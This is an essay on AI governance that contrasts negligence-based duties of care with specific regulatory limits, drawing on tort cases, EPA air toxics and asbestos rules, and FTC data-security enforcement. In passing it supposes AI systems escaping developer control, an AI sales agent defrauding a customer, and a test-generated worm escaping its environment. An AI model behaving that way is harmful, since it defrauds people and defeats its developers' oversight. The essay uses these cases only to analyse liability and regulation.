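# From a general duty of care to specific, enforceable limits for developers of advanced AI

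## What a duty of care requires, and how it differs from a specific limit

A government that wants companies to act safely can write its law in two ways. It can set a general standard such as a duty of care, which is a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions against foreseeable harm to others, and let judges or officials decide case by case what is reasonable. Or it can set a specific limit in advance, such as a number, a mandatory test or a ban, so that anyone can check compliance. Drivers are subject to both, so a driver who stays below the speed limit on an icy road may still have to pay for a crash if that speed was unreasonable in those conditions.

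So far, AI developers have been governed much more by a general standard than by specific limits. In the United States, frontier developers, the companies that train AI models at or near the highest level of capability, owe a duty of care, as nearly everyone does, but few laws specify what they must test or what they may not build. Legislators in California, the European Union and the US Congress have been trying to add more detail. They must decide how much of a safety duty to spell out, who should spell it out and when, as regulators of air pollution, chemicals, data security, workplaces and offshore oil had to before them.

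### Negligence

In common-law countries such as the United States and Britain, the duty of care belongs to negligence, the most general part of tort law. Tort law is the largely judge-made law under which injured people sue for compensation. *Negligence Liability for AI Developers* (Choi, 2024) divides a negligence claim into duty, breach, causation and injury. The injured person must show that the claim is more likely true than not.

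Duty is usually easy to establish. Modern courts treat it as a general obligation not to create unreasonable risks for others, so defendants seldom dispute it. But it does not cover every harm. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), describes an AI sales agent that defrauds a customer because its developer was careless. The customer would recover nothing under existing doctrine, because courts recognise a duty to prevent purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances.

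A person breaches a duty of care by failing to act as a reasonably prudent person would have. Courts give little weight to personal excuses. A newly licensed teenager has to drive as carefully as a professional racing driver, and Choi would expect an unpaid hobbyist who builds AI models to know what a prudent modeller knows. A jury normally decides whether there was a breach.

Causation requires that the injury would not have happened without the careless act, and that the link between them is not too remote or unforeseeable. With AI, the first requirement can stop a claim before it begins. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) points out that if a thief uses an AI system to steal someone's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI played any part.

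Finally, somebody must suffer harm. In Choi's example, a driver runs a red light and hits nobody. The police can issue a ticket, but there is no negligence claim. A developer that skips every safety test but harms nobody also faces no negligence claim, and it may not have broken any rule that carries a penalty.

### The tugs without radios

Most of the argument in a negligence case is about breach, and an obvious defence is that the defendant did what everyone else in the trade does. Learned Hand, a judge on the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, addressed that defence in *The T. J. Hooper* (Hand, 1932). In March 1928, two tugs, the *Hooper* and the *Montrose*, were towing coal barges from Virginia to New York. They passed the shelter of the Delaware Breakwater around midnight in fair weather. By noon the next day a gale was blowing, and each tug lost the last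 barge in its tow.

Four other tows had already put into the breakwater after their masters received forecasts of rising wind. The evening forecast was worse, but the *Hooper* and the *Montrose* missed it because the only radio receivers aboard belonged to the crew and did not work. Only one shipping line supplied its tugs with radios. In a passage reprinted in Whitney's *The T.J. Hooper*, a case brief for economics students, Hand allowed that common practice is usually prudent, but wrote that "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in taking up new devices and that "Courts must in the end say what is required." He held the tugs liable because a reliable receiver cost little and gave a tow a great deal of protection.

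*Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) applies the case to AI. On its reading, the court found a breach even though going without a radio was common practice. It concludes that voluntary frameworks, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, can already carry legal force as evidence of reasonable practice. The principle is sound, but Hand's ruling was narrower. He said there was no custom at all about radios, since some tugs had them and some did not. Where some operators have thought a device necessary, he said, a court can at least call them right and the others too slack.

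The narrower version may matter more for an AI developer, because it lets one careful rival raise the standard for everyone. Ramakrishnan lists a similar statutory rule among his options for legislatures. A developer that wrongfully caused a catastrophe would face penalties or extra damages, and its directors would face personal liability, if it had left out a concrete precaution that a comparable developer used and that would plausibly have prevented the catastrophe.

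### The Hand formula

Hand expressed the idea algebraically fifteen years later, in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). The case concerned the *Anna C*, a barge loaded with flour that broke loose with five others in New York harbour in January 1944. It drifted against a tanker. The tanker's propeller made a hole in the barge, which sank. Nearby tugs had pumps and could have kept it afloat, but the man in charge of the barge had gone ashore twenty-one hours earlier, and nobody was aboard to notice the leak.

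Had the owner been careless in leaving her empty? Hand went through thirteen earlier decisions, the oldest from 1843. Some had blamed the absence of a bargee and others had excused it, and he concluded that no general rule existed. There could not be one, he reasoned, because the owner's duty depends on three things that vary with place and time: the probability of an accident (P), the size of the resulting loss (L) and the burden of adequate precautions (B). An owner who omits a precaution is liable if

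B < P × L.

The probability that a barge breaks loose (P) is higher when a storm threatens or when tugs are constantly shifting barges about. The burden of keeping a bargee aboard (B) is greater because he has to go ashore sometimes. Hand decided only that the *Anna C* should have had someone aboard during the working hours of daylight, unless the bargee had an excuse for being away. He left open whether someone had to be aboard at night, so after a century of lawsuits, barge owners had an answer only for daytime in a crowded wartime harbour.

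The formula could apply, for example, to a $10 million safeguard against an accident that would do $1 trillion of damage.

- If the chance of the accident is one in a million, the expected loss is $1 million. The safeguard costs more than that, and a company may leave it out without being negligent.
- If the chance is one in ten thousand, the expected loss is $100 million, and the company owes the safeguard.

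The answer changes when the probability of harm crosses B divided by L, which here is one in 100,000. Both calculations assume that the safeguard removes the whole risk. If it removed only a twentieth of a one-in-10,000 risk, it would save an expected $5 million, which is less than it costs, so the duty of care would not require it.

The result therefore depends on P. For moored barges, judges could draw on a hundred years of accidents. No such record exists for an AI system that helps someone build a biological weapon or escapes its developer's control. If one competent expert puts the chance at one in a million and another at one in ten thousand, the formula can give opposite answers even when applied correctly. The company cannot know in advance which estimate will prevail, because a jury will choose after the accident, having seen the harm, and another jury might choose differently. The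 injured person carries the burden of proof, so the company wins if the evidence is evenly balanced. But that rule only determines who loses a lawsuit and does not help an engineer decide what to build. In that sense, the duty has no settled content.

Judges do not generally do these sums, though. Wright, in *Hand, Posner, and the Myth of the "Hand Formula"*, argues that courts seldom mention the test and that it almost never explains their decisions, which rest on ideas of justice about the rights and relationships of the parties. Hand himself mentioned it in eleven opinions in five decades as a federal judge, all between 1938 and 1949, and never used it to settle whether someone had been negligent. In *Moisan v. Loftus*, Hand (1949) said such factors were useful for little more than to "center attention" on whichever one might decide the case. The unknown P is therefore a slightly smaller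 problem, because a jury can call it careless to release a powerful model with no testing at all, whatever the odds were. But this helps much less with the question developers actually face, which is how much testing is enough.

Choi thinks reasonableness works well as a test where a community shares norms, but badly where opinion is deeply split. Long efforts to define "reasonable" software development have made little progress, and NIST notes in its AI framework a "current lack of consensus on robust and verifiable measurement methods". He sees some grounds for hope because there are few commercial developers and they use rather similar techniques. Still, he thinks the standard for doctors and lawyers arguably fits AI better. Under that standard, a professional is liable only for departing from an established practice of the field, and a minority school of practice counts as established.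 This would give the duty firmer content and still catch plainly unacceptable conduct. The drawback is that a whole profession can lag, as the tugs case showed, and a standard based on its practice would then lag too.

Writing "reasonable care" into a statute, as California's 2024 AI safety bill proposed, does not settle what the phrase requires. *We're Not Ready for AI Liability*, a 2025 guest commentary in AI Frontiers, complained that nobody had settled what "reasonable protections" or "unreasonable risk" meant in the state bills then pending, and questioned whether judges or state attorneys general had the technical knowledge to decide.

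### Before the harm and after it

Negligence law applies after someone has been injured. A regulator can act on the breach alone: it can inspect, fine a company that has hurt nobody, or refuse a licence before the dangerous activity starts. An agency can enforce a vague duty in advance, and an injured person can rely on a precise one, so how specific a duty is does not determine who enforces it. Van der Merwe and colleagues note that when a defendant has broken a statute meant to prevent the kind of harm that followed, courts often treat the violation as powerful or even conclusive evidence of negligence. But courts usually regard compliance with the statute as necessary for reasonable care, not sufficient.

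Whether enforcement comes before or after an accident may not matter much when accidents are small and frequent, but it matters when they are very large. In the earlier example of a trillion-dollar accident with a one in ten thousand chance of happening, the duty of care requires the company to install a $10 million safeguard. But a company worth $50 billion cannot pay more than that in damages, so its expected bill is only $5 million, and it can expect to save money by leaving the safeguard out. Damages stop working as an incentive at about the point where the harm exceeds the company's worth. Ramakrishnan adds that a developer that already expects a ruinous judgment may take further risks in the hope of earning enough to survive it, because it has little left to lose.

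Lawsuits also produce law slowly, because years or decades can pass between a claim and a final judgment, and the parties settle most viable claims before a court decides them. Megan Garcia sued the chatbot company Character.AI and Google after her 14-year-old son, who had formed an intense attachment to a chatbot, died by suicide. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case. By January 2026 the companies had agreed to settle it and four related cases, so no jury will decide what reasonable care required of that chatbot's developer.

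Perhaps the most awkward effect of liability is that it can discourage a developer from looking hard for dangers in its models, since any it writes down become evidence for a future plaintiff. Ramakrishnan regards this as a general feature of liability that is unusually disturbing in AI, because the companies have the expertise and society depends on them to find the risks. A regulator can remove the advantage of not looking by requiring the investigation.

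### Rules and standards

Legal theorists discuss the wider choice between specific limits and general standards as one between "rules" and "standards". *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) treats it as a question of when to do the work of determining what the law requires. With a rule, the lawmaker does this work first, through research and drafting. A standard costs less to write, but every company must then pay for advice on what it probably means, and a court must again work out its meaning to apply it to past conduct. The argument for predictability is that people are more likely to comply if they can find out cheaply, before acting, how the law applies to them.

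A rule is therefore worth its drafting cost when the same question comes up often. One official study of the right width for a fire exit spares thousands of builders from commissioning their own. Frontier AI seems less repetitive, because only a handful of developers each train a few leading models, and the answer for one model may be stale by the next. On cost alone, then, a standard seems a fair choice. But when a standard is enforced through damages, courts decide what it requires only after somebody has acted, which is too late for the worst accidents. The company also knows far better than any judge or official what a safeguard would cost (B), and under a standard it gains by exaggerating that cost.

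Rules can go out of date, and companies can obey the letter while defeating the purpose. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so may pose risks on a large scale, if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, the single arithmetic steps a computer performs). A developer that stays just below this threshold avoids the presumption, however capable the model is. The drafters evidently anticipated this. As Kierans and colleagues describe, the European Commission may also designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent. This power is in effect a standard that can cover models the rule misses.

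A general duty of care covers more than any list of rules, because a rule covers only the hazards that its drafters thought of. In one scenario that van der Merwe and colleagues devised in 2024, researchers testing a model ask it to write a sophisticated computer worm, and the worm escapes the test environment and damages machines across the world. The company could be liable although no statute mentions worms or tests. Ramakrishnan makes the same point about a developer's internal use of a model, the theft of a model that the developer failed to secure, and the free release of a model for anyone to download. Negligence already applies to all of these cases, while product liability, the law on defective goods, is hard to apply because nobody has sold anything.

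A duty of care also adapts to changes in technology. When safeguards improve, reasonable care comes to include them without new legislation. Negligence law can take into account the benefits of a risky activity to people outside the company, which strict liability (payment for harm regardless of fault) tends to ignore. An industry will probably find it harder to win over the courts of fifty states than a single agency.

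These are strong arguments, and I think the reach of the duty is the one that no rulebook can match.

Even Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence law more fully than most writers on AI, does not think it is enough. In a 2024 newspaper article, "Tort Law Is the Best Way to Regulate AI", he suggested that detailed regulation might be premature, partly because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet emerged. By 2026 he was calling regulation in advance of harm "urgently required" and wanted officials or independent experts to have the power to check that developers investigate and reduce their risks. Other writers propose that regulators start with principles and turn them into rules as knowledge grows.

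### The five parts of an enforceable limit

Turning a general duty into a limit that someone can enforce takes more than choosing a number. A working limit has five parts, and a speed limit shows all of them:

1. a thing measured (the speed of a car);
2. a threshold (70 miles an hour);
3. a method of measurement (a calibrated radar gun);
4. someone who checks (the police);
5. a consequence (a fine, and eventually the loss of a licence).

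A limit fails if any of these parts is missing. Without an agreed method, each side uses its own measurement and the dispute goes back to the experts. If no one checks, compliance is in effect voluntary. A mandatory test has the same parts, with a pass mark as its threshold, and so does a ban, with a threshold of zero.

The EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP triggers further obligations but does not cap how much computation a developer may use. It measures an input to training, which is easier to count than the danger that worries legislators. NIST's remark about measurement methods suggests that a method for measuring the danger itself is often missing.

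Breaching a duty of "reasonable care" has a consequence, and a court decides whether a developer breached it once somebody has been injured. The duty does not specify a quantity, a threshold or a method, so a regulator who wants to enforce it before an injury occurs has to find those elsewhere.

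## American air pollution and chemical law: two general standards that produced few limits

The US Congress twice gave the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a general standard for dangerous substances and left the agency to turn it into specific limits. The Clean Air Act of 1970 covered poisons in outdoor air, and the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 covered chemicals in commerce. Unlike a court in a negligence case, EPA did not have to wait for an injury. It had scientists, inspectors and the power to write binding rules, but it produced very few limits under either law.

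### An "ample margin of safety"

Section 112 of the Clean Air Act covered hazardous air pollutants, meaning those likely to cause death or serious illness. EPA had to list each pollutant it intended to regulate, propose an emission standard and hold a hearing. Then, within a fixed period, it had to issue the standard or find that the substance was not hazardous. The standard had to provide "an ample margin of safety to protect the public health", which Congress did not define.

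By 1990 EPA had listed eight pollutants and issued standards for seven of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Hazardous Air Pollutants Under the Clean Air Act* (2026) lists the seven as beryllium, mercury, vinyl chloride, asbestos, benzene, radionuclides and arsenic. The eighth, coke oven emissions, got its standard later. The seven standards applied only to certain sources of each pollutant. Meanwhile, American industry was releasing more than 2.7 billion pounds of toxic air pollutants a year, according to EPA's *1990 Clean Air Act Amendment Summary*.

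The main obstacle to setting limits was EPA's assumption that carcinogens have no safe dose. For many other poisons, a regulator can find a dose below which nobody is harmed and set the limit somewhat lower. But every pollutant EPA had listed or planned to list by 1987, apart from mercury, was a carcinogen. Read literally, the Act allowed only a limit of zero for carcinogens. EPA calculated in 1979 that such a limit would end coal and nuclear power, steelmaking, oil refining and the smelting of virtually any mineral.

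So each time EPA listed a carcinogen, it had to choose between closing an industry and defending in court a standard that left some people at risk, which helps explain why it listed so few. Marchant and Brownell (1989), in *Vinyl Chloride*, blamed the programme's troubles on a basic dispute over which factors EPA could consider and how much risk was acceptable. Another reason for the few listings was that many people, as Garrett and Winner (1992) recall in *Regulation of Hazardous Emissions*, thought these substances mainly threatened factory workers, whom a different agency already protected. That view became hard to hold in 1989, when the first national inventory of toxic releases came out.

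### The vinyl chloride ruling

EPA's 1975 proposed standard for vinyl chloride, a gas used to make plastics, illustrates the dispute. The agency considered banning all emissions, but thought that closing an entire industry was not justified to remove a risk "of unknown dimensions". It instead proposed to require the lowest emissions that the best available control technology could achieve.

The final standard of 1976 would cut emissions by 95 percent. EPA estimated that uncontrolled plants were causing between less than one and twenty cancers a year among the 4.6 million people who lived near them. After the cut, they would cause at most about one a year. The agency never stated whether that was safe.

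An environmental group sued and settled. Under the settlement, EPA proposed in 1977 to lower the limit for some sources from 10 parts per million to 5 and to adopt zero as an eventual goal. It took no final action for more than seven years. In 1985 it withdrew the proposal, partly because no technology had consistently done better than the existing standard required. Another environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), challenged the withdrawal in the federal appeals court in Washington.

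In *Natural Resources Defense Council, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency* (1987), the full court rejected both sides' readings of the Act. NRDC argued that EPA had to require zero emissions whenever it could not identify a harmless level. Judge Robert Bork wrote that Congress had asked for the Administrator's judgment, and that "safe" did not mean "risk-free", a point he took from the Supreme Court's 1980 ruling on benzene in workplaces. NRDC's reading would have shut down much of the economy, and Bork did not believe Congress had intended that when no member had mentioned it.

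EPA's own reading fared no better. At the hearing a judge asked its lawyer about a pollutant known to cause harm at 100 parts per million. The lawyer answered that EPA could set the limit at 99 if that was the lowest feasible level and going lower would cost far too much. On that view a standard could satisfy the Act without making anybody safe. The D.C. Circuit therefore required EPA to work in two steps:

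1. It must decide what level is "safe", meaning that the remaining risk is acceptable, by looking at health alone. If no level is acceptable, the limit is zero.
2. It may then set the limit lower still, to provide the ample margin, and at this step it may consider cost and technology.

The court left the number to EPA. In its next rulemaking, on benzene, the agency proposed several options, including a lifetime cancer risk of either 1 in 10,000 or 1 in a million for the most exposed person, and a total of one fatal cancer a year across the population. In 1989 it chose to weigh all the health evidence but presume that the most exposed person's risk should not exceed 1 in 10,000. EPA models that risk for a hypothetical person who stays in one spot beside the plant, breathing its emissions 24 hours a day for 70 years.

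After nineteen years, "ample margin of safety" had a defined quantity to measure, a method for measuring it and a threshold. EPA still works this way, according to the Congressional Research Service. It must reduce risks above 1 in 10,000, can leave risks below 1 in a million alone, and has discretion in between. A vague phrase can evidently become something close to a specific limit without any change in the statute, but Congress had already lost patience by the time this one did.

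### The 1990 replacement

The Clean Air Act Amendments of 1990 rewrote section 112. The new scheme works as follows:

1. Congress itself listed 189 pollutants. Anyone who wants to remove a substance from the list must produce adequate data showing that it is not expected to cause harm.
2. EPA lists the categories of industrial plant that emit them. A "major source" is one that can emit 10 tons a year of a single listed pollutant, or 25 tons of several combined.
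3. EPA writes an emission standard for each category of major source. Congress wanted the first 40 categories done within two years, a quarter of all categories within four years, half within seven and the rest within ten, which meant by November 2000.
4. Each standard requires the greatest reduction that EPA considers achievable, taking account of cost, but the standard may not be weaker than a floor set by the best performers. Existing plants have at most three years to comply.
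5. Within eight years of issuing a standard, EPA must assess the health risk that remains and tighten the standard if it does not provide an ample margin of safety. It must also check at least every eight years whether control technology has improved.

The law kept the old phrase but applied it at the end of the process instead of the start, so EPA could now impose requirements before deciding what was safe.

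The floor in step 4 is the most original part. For existing plants, it is the average emission level of the best-performing 12 percent of plants in the category. If the category has fewer than 30 plants, EPA averages the best five. A new plant must match the best-controlled similar plant.

Suppose a category contains 50 plants that release the same solvent while making the same product. Twelve percent of 50 is 6. The six cleanest plants release 2, 3, 3, 4, 5 and 7 grams of solvent per tonne of product, and the other 44 release between 8 and 60. The floor is

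(2 + 3 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 7) ÷ 6 = 4 grams per tonne.

EPA may not let existing plants emit more than 4 grams. Forty-six of the 50 have to make cuts, including two of the six whose performance produced that figure, and a plant that emits 40 grams has to cut 90 percent. A new plant may emit no more than 2 grams. EPA can set a limit below 4 grams for existing plants if it judges the extra cost worthwhile, but it cannot set a higher one on the grounds that meeting 4 grams is expensive.

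Congress stopped requiring EPA to estimate the probability and size of the harm, two of the terms in the Hand formula, before acting. It had EPA look instead at what some companies were already doing, so nobody has to know how many cancers the solvent causes. The reasoning is much like that in the case of the tugs without radios, except that polluters learn the limit in advance and it applies to the whole category.

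The method sets a lax floor for an industry in which even the cleanest plants pollute heavily. It also works less well with few companies. If a category had only five plants, releasing 2, 3, 10, 30 and 55 grams, the "best five" would be all of them and the floor would be their average, 20 grams, which is ten times what the cleanest plant releases. Anyone who wanted to use the formula for frontier AI, which has only a handful of developers, would have to change it.

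Limits on routine emissions would do little to prevent a rare disaster like the 1984 gas release from a chemical plant in Bhopal, India, which killed thousands of people. In the 1990 amendments, Congress therefore added a "general duty" for plant owners to identify the hazards of accidental releases, design and maintain a safe facility, and limit the consequences of any release that occurs. This duty covers any extremely hazardous substance, listed or not. EPA can impose penalties for a breach, and its guidance explains some of what the duty requires: owners should follow their industry's codes, understand what is unusual about their own plant, and know about accidents elsewhere in the industry. Some facilities must also file a detailed risk management plan.

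### Late standards and lower emissions

Measured by the number of rules, the new programme was more effective than the old one, though Wichers, Cooke and colleagues (1992) had warned that it might not be. GAO's *Clean Air Act* (2006), a review by Congress's auditors, counted 96 standards issued between 1993 and 2004, covering all 158 categories of major source. The old law had produced standards for seven pollutants in twenty years.

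EPA issued nearly all of the new standards late, though. It met the deadline for 4 of the 158 categories and was up to a year late for 23, one to two years late for 68, and more than two years late for 63. Officials blamed missing emissions data and the complexity of the plants, and the programme had a lower priority than reducing smog. When EPA missed a deadline, outside groups sued, and courts set new ones. Senior officials told GAO that these lawsuits largely determined what the programme worked on.

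The later reviews have gone worse. The EPA Office of Inspector General found in *The EPA Needs to Develop a Strategy to Complete Overdue Residual Risk* (2022) that by November 2021 reviews were overdue for 93 of 169 categories, almost half of them by more than five years. EPA had begun work on only 28 of the 93, and in 25 of those cases it started because of a court order, a legal settlement or an earlier recommendation from the Inspector General. A combined review of risk and technology takes roughly three to six years, so an agency that starts close to the deadline will miss it.

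The list has barely changed. Since 1990 EPA has removed four substances and added one, a solvent called 1-bromopropane, in 2022. By one estimate that GAO cites, about 300 new chemicals enter commerce every year. Another study screened 1,086 chemicals and found 44 that deserved consideration for the list. Congress avoided twenty more years of argument about which substances to regulate, but nobody keeps the list up to date, which is the usual drawback of a specific rule.

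Estimated emissions of all listed pollutants fell from 7.1 million tons a year in the early 1990s to 4.6 million in 2002. Those totals include cars and small businesses such as dry cleaners. Major industrial sources, which the 96 standards targeted, accounted for 27 percent of the first total and 20 percent of the second, so their emissions fell by about half, from roughly 1.9 million tons to 0.9 million. EPA later reported to Congress that emissions from all stationary sources had fallen by about 1.5 million tons a year, and that benzene had fallen by 66 percent and mercury from man-made sources by nearly 60 percent.

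These figures deserve some caution because EPA has changed how it estimates emissions, other clean-air rules cut the same pollutants as a side effect, and a ton of one substance may be far more dangerous than a ton of another. Still, changes in estimation methods alone can't easily explain such a large fall in emissions from the sources the standards covered.

Whether the programme was worth the money is less clear. EPA estimated that the first 21 standards would cost industry $780 million in 2000 and $840 million in 2010, in 1990 dollars. The 2000 figure was about 4 percent of the cost of the 1990 amendments that year. In a 2004 review, the White House budget office judged the new design more effective than the old one, but criticised it for limiting companies' flexibility and producing costs greater than its benefits. The claim about costs and benefits looks poorly supported. GAO found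 in 2006 that EPA had never put a money value on the programme's health benefits, because nobody knew how much a small cut in exposure to each of 187 chemicals reduced disease. The floor lets a regulator set limits without knowing the risk, but a regulator that doesn't know the risk may be unable to show afterwards how much the public gained.

A government can also loosen a specific limit. In 2024 EPA tightened its standards for mercury and other toxic emissions from coal-fired power plants. In February 2026 it repealed the changes and restored the weaker 2012 limits, according to *Terrible Toxics* (2026), a briefing by Environmental Protection Network, an advocacy group that opposes the repeal. The Senate then declined to take up a resolution against the repeal. Power plants must still meet the 2012 limits.

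### "Unreasonable risk"

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let EPA regulate a chemical that presented "an unreasonable risk of injury to health or the environment". Under section 6, EPA could ban the chemical, limit its quantity or use, or require warning labels, record-keeping or notices to customers. EPA had to choose the "least burdensome" requirement that would protect people adequately. It also had to consider the chemical's benefits, the substitutes for it and the effect on the economy. A court had to strike down a rule unless "substantial evidence" supported it, a more demanding test than most agency rules face.

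Courts read "unreasonable risk" in laws of this kind as requiring "a balancing test like that familiar in tort law". This is the Hand formula again, but a jury applies it to one accident that has already happened, while EPA had to apply it in advance to every use of a chemical and show that no milder measure would be enough.

Asbestos was about as strong a candidate for a ban as EPA was likely to find. Manufacturers had used the fire-resistant mineral in brakes, pipes, roofing and insulation, and its dust causes lung cancer and other fatal diseases. EPA began work in 1979, had a panel review more than a hundred studies, and concluded in 1986 that the risk was unreasonable. In 1989 it issued a rule that would ban almost all asbestos products in stages in 1990, 1993 and 1996. It expected the rule to save 202 lives over thirteen years, or 148 if it discounted lives saved in later years, at a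 cost of $450 million to $800 million.

### The asbestos ban in court

Manufacturers and others sued, and in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi threw out most of the ban. The court mainly faulted EPA for comparing only two situations, no further regulation and no asbestos. EPA had considered five versions of a ban, but they differed only in their dates. The court held that EPA should have calculated the costs and benefits of each measure, starting with the least burdensome, and could choose a ban only if every less burdensome measure proved inadequate.

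The Fifth Circuit also went through the figures product by product, and for some products they were awkward for EPA:

| Product | Lives saved over 13 years | Cost ($ million) | Cost per life saved ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaskets | 32 | 207–263 | 6–8 |
| Paper products | 0.60 | 4–5 | 7–8 |
| Coatings | 3.33 | 46–181 | 14–54 |
| Pipe | 3 | 128–227 | 43–76 |
| Shingles | 0.32 | 23–34 | 72–106 |

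EPA argued that the ban would save more lives after the thirteen years ended. It had counted those lives only as "unquantified benefits". The judges accepted that such benefits could decide a close case, but they thought thirteen years was far too short for a disease that takes decades to appear. A twenty-year-old starting work would still be in danger more than thirty years after EPA stopped counting.

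Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the lives EPA expected the ban to save, at a comparatively low cost per life. The court said it would have been tempted to uphold that part of the ban if the dispute had been only about those figures, but it struck it down because EPA had not properly examined milder measures or the safety of the alternatives. Engineers commissioned by EPA could not say whether asbestos-free replacement brakes would stop older cars as well as asbestos brakes did, and worse brakes might kill more people than asbestos did.

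The most likely substitute for the banned pipes was PVC, which is made from vinyl chloride. The judges cited the 1987 case's estimate of up to twenty cancers a year around vinyl chloride plants and asked why EPA had not compared that risk with the few lives the pipe ban would save.

Some of these mistakes were EPA's own. For gaskets, almost 80 percent of the expected benefit depended on exposure estimates that EPA adopted after the public hearings had closed, so nobody could challenge them. A more careful agency might have kept the ban on asbestos in the brakes of new cars, a ban the court called apparently reasonable. The Act still allowed bans, but justifying one took so much work that EPA's ten years of effort on a notorious carcinogen were not enough.

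Parts of the asbestos ban survived. The ruling let EPA ban products that had already left the market, and EPA's *Asbestos Ban and Phase Out* lists flooring felt, rollboard, and corrugated, commercial and specialty paper as still banned, along with any new use of asbestos. After the ruling, as Rothschild (2024) recounts, EPA gave up using the old Act to ban chemicals, and people came to regard the law as a dead letter. Some 60,000 chemicals were on the market when the Act began. In its first forty years, EPA used it to restrict only five existing chemicals or groups of chemicals: PCBs, chlorofluorocarbons, dioxin, hexavalent chromium and asbestos. The ban on PCBs, a family of toxic industrial fluids, hardly counts as a success for the general standard, because the Act itself specifically required it.

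### The 2016 reform and chrysotile asbestos

In 2016 Congress amended the Act with large majorities from both parties. It kept the words "unreasonable risk" but changed almost everything around them. EPA must now decide whether a risk is unreasonable without considering cost, and can consider cost only when choosing what to do about the risk. The court had required a similar sequence under section 112 in 1987. Congress also removed the "least burdensome" requirement and set a timetable for evaluating existing chemicals. EPA has about three years to evaluate each one and, if it finds an unreasonable risk, about two more to issue a rule, although it can extend both periods.

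Asbestos was among the first ten chemicals that EPA chose. In March 2024 the agency banned chrysotile, the only form of asbestos that American companies still imported. The rule gave some chlorine manufacturers, which use asbestos in their equipment, up to twelve years to convert. Opponents challenged the rule in the Fifth Circuit, the court that had rejected the 1989 ban. In June 2025 EPA told the court that it would reconsider the rule, but it dropped that plan a month later, leaving the ban in force and the lawsuit unresolved.

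### Separating the causes

Vague wording does not fully explain why the two standards produced so few limits. "Ample margin of safety" is still in the Clean Air Act, and "unreasonable risk" in the chemicals Act. EPA issued 96 standards after Congress changed the procedure around the first phrase, and banned chrysotile after Congress changed the procedure around the second. Vagueness did harm the air programme, because for seventeen years nobody knew whether EPA could consider cost. It was probably not the main problem with the chemicals Act, where the judges had little trouble saying what the words required.

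The burden of proof explains much more of the asbestos defeat. EPA had to prove that the risk was unreasonable and that every milder measure would fail, while manufacturers did not have to prove anything about their products' safety. The burden was less one-sided under Section 112, because once EPA had listed a pollutant, it had to issue a standard unless it found that the substance was not hazardous. A 1970 Senate bill would have gone further by prohibiting all emissions of a listed substance unless the evidence showed that they were harmless, but Congress dropped that idea. Congress revived a milder form of it with the 1990 list, which requires anyone who wants a substance removed to produce the data.

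The air programme suffered more from the lack of a timetable. The old section 112 set a time limit for action on a pollutant once EPA had listed it, but no schedule for working through the many unlisted pollutants. EPA was also able to leave its 1977 vinyl chloride proposal unfinished for more than seven years. EPA was late on 154 categories under the deadlines set in 1990, but those deadlines let outsiders take it to court over missed dates, and it finished the work four years behind schedule.

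Courts have both overturned EPA's rules and forced the agency to act. In the asbestos case, a court struck down a limit that had taken ten years of work. In the air programme, courts told EPA which question to answer about vinyl chloride and later forced it to write standards and reviews that it had put off. The results differed in large part because the challengers had to show different things. A group that sues over a missed deadline needs to show little more than that the date has passed. A manufacturer suing under the 1976 Act needed to find only one milder measure that EPA had not properly examined, and there nearly always was one, because the options ranged from total bans to warning labels.

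## Data security: an order to be "reasonable" that a court would not enforce

EPA had statutes about pollution, but the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, had no general statute about data security. Congress has passed security laws only for some kinds of information, such as medical and financial records. The FTC therefore had to rely on Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, a general law that has prohibited "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" since 1938.

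Congress deliberately left the meaning of "unfair" open. In 1914, a Senate committee reasoned that if the law listed twenty unfair practices, businesses could invent others, as the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit recalled in *Federal Trade Commission v. Wyndham Worldwide Corporation* (2015). After a controversial campaign against children's advertising in the 1970s, the FTC adopted a narrower test, which Congress added to the Act in 1994. Under this test, a practice is unfair only if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition.

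### One settlement at a time

The FTC brought its first security cases against companies that had broken their own privacy policies. From 2005 the agency also argued that poor security was unfair whatever the company had promised. By 2017 it had brought more than sixty cases of both kinds, according to *LabMD FTC Tackling Unfair Data Security Practices Eleventh Circuit* (2017), a paper from the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group.

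Most of the companies settled, accepting an order without admitting anything. Smith, who then ran the FTC's consumer protection bureau, writes in *New and improved FTC data security orders* (2020) that these orders usually required a comprehensive security programme, which an outsider would assess every two years. The FTC issued no general rule on what Section 5 required, perhaps partly because Congress makes it follow an unusually burdensome procedure for such rules. In 2014 an FTC official testified that the standard was "Section 5 and reasonableness", and that an expert witness would explain why a particular company had fallen short. The company quoted him in a court filing, Cause of Action's *Appellant's Request for Judicial Notice* (2014).

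### Wyndham and fair notice

The hotel group Wyndham refused to settle. Hackers had broken into its systems three times in 2008 and 2009 and taken the card details of more than 619,000 people, which led to at least $10.6 million of fraud. The FTC alleged that Wyndham let its hotels store card numbers in readable text and used no firewall at critical points. At one hotel, the user name and password for remote access were both "micros", the name of the company that made the system.

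Wyndham replied that nobody had told it what security the law required, and that it had a right to know this with "ascertainable certainty" before the FTC could hold it liable. The Third Circuit disagreed. It reasoned that companies are entitled to that much certainty when a court defers to an agency's reading of the law, because the agency may choose any reasonable reading and its choice is hard to predict. But Wyndham had repeatedly insisted that there was no FTC reading to defer to. The judges would therefore interpret the statute themselves, and Wyndham had enough notice if it could foresee that a court might find its conduct unfair.

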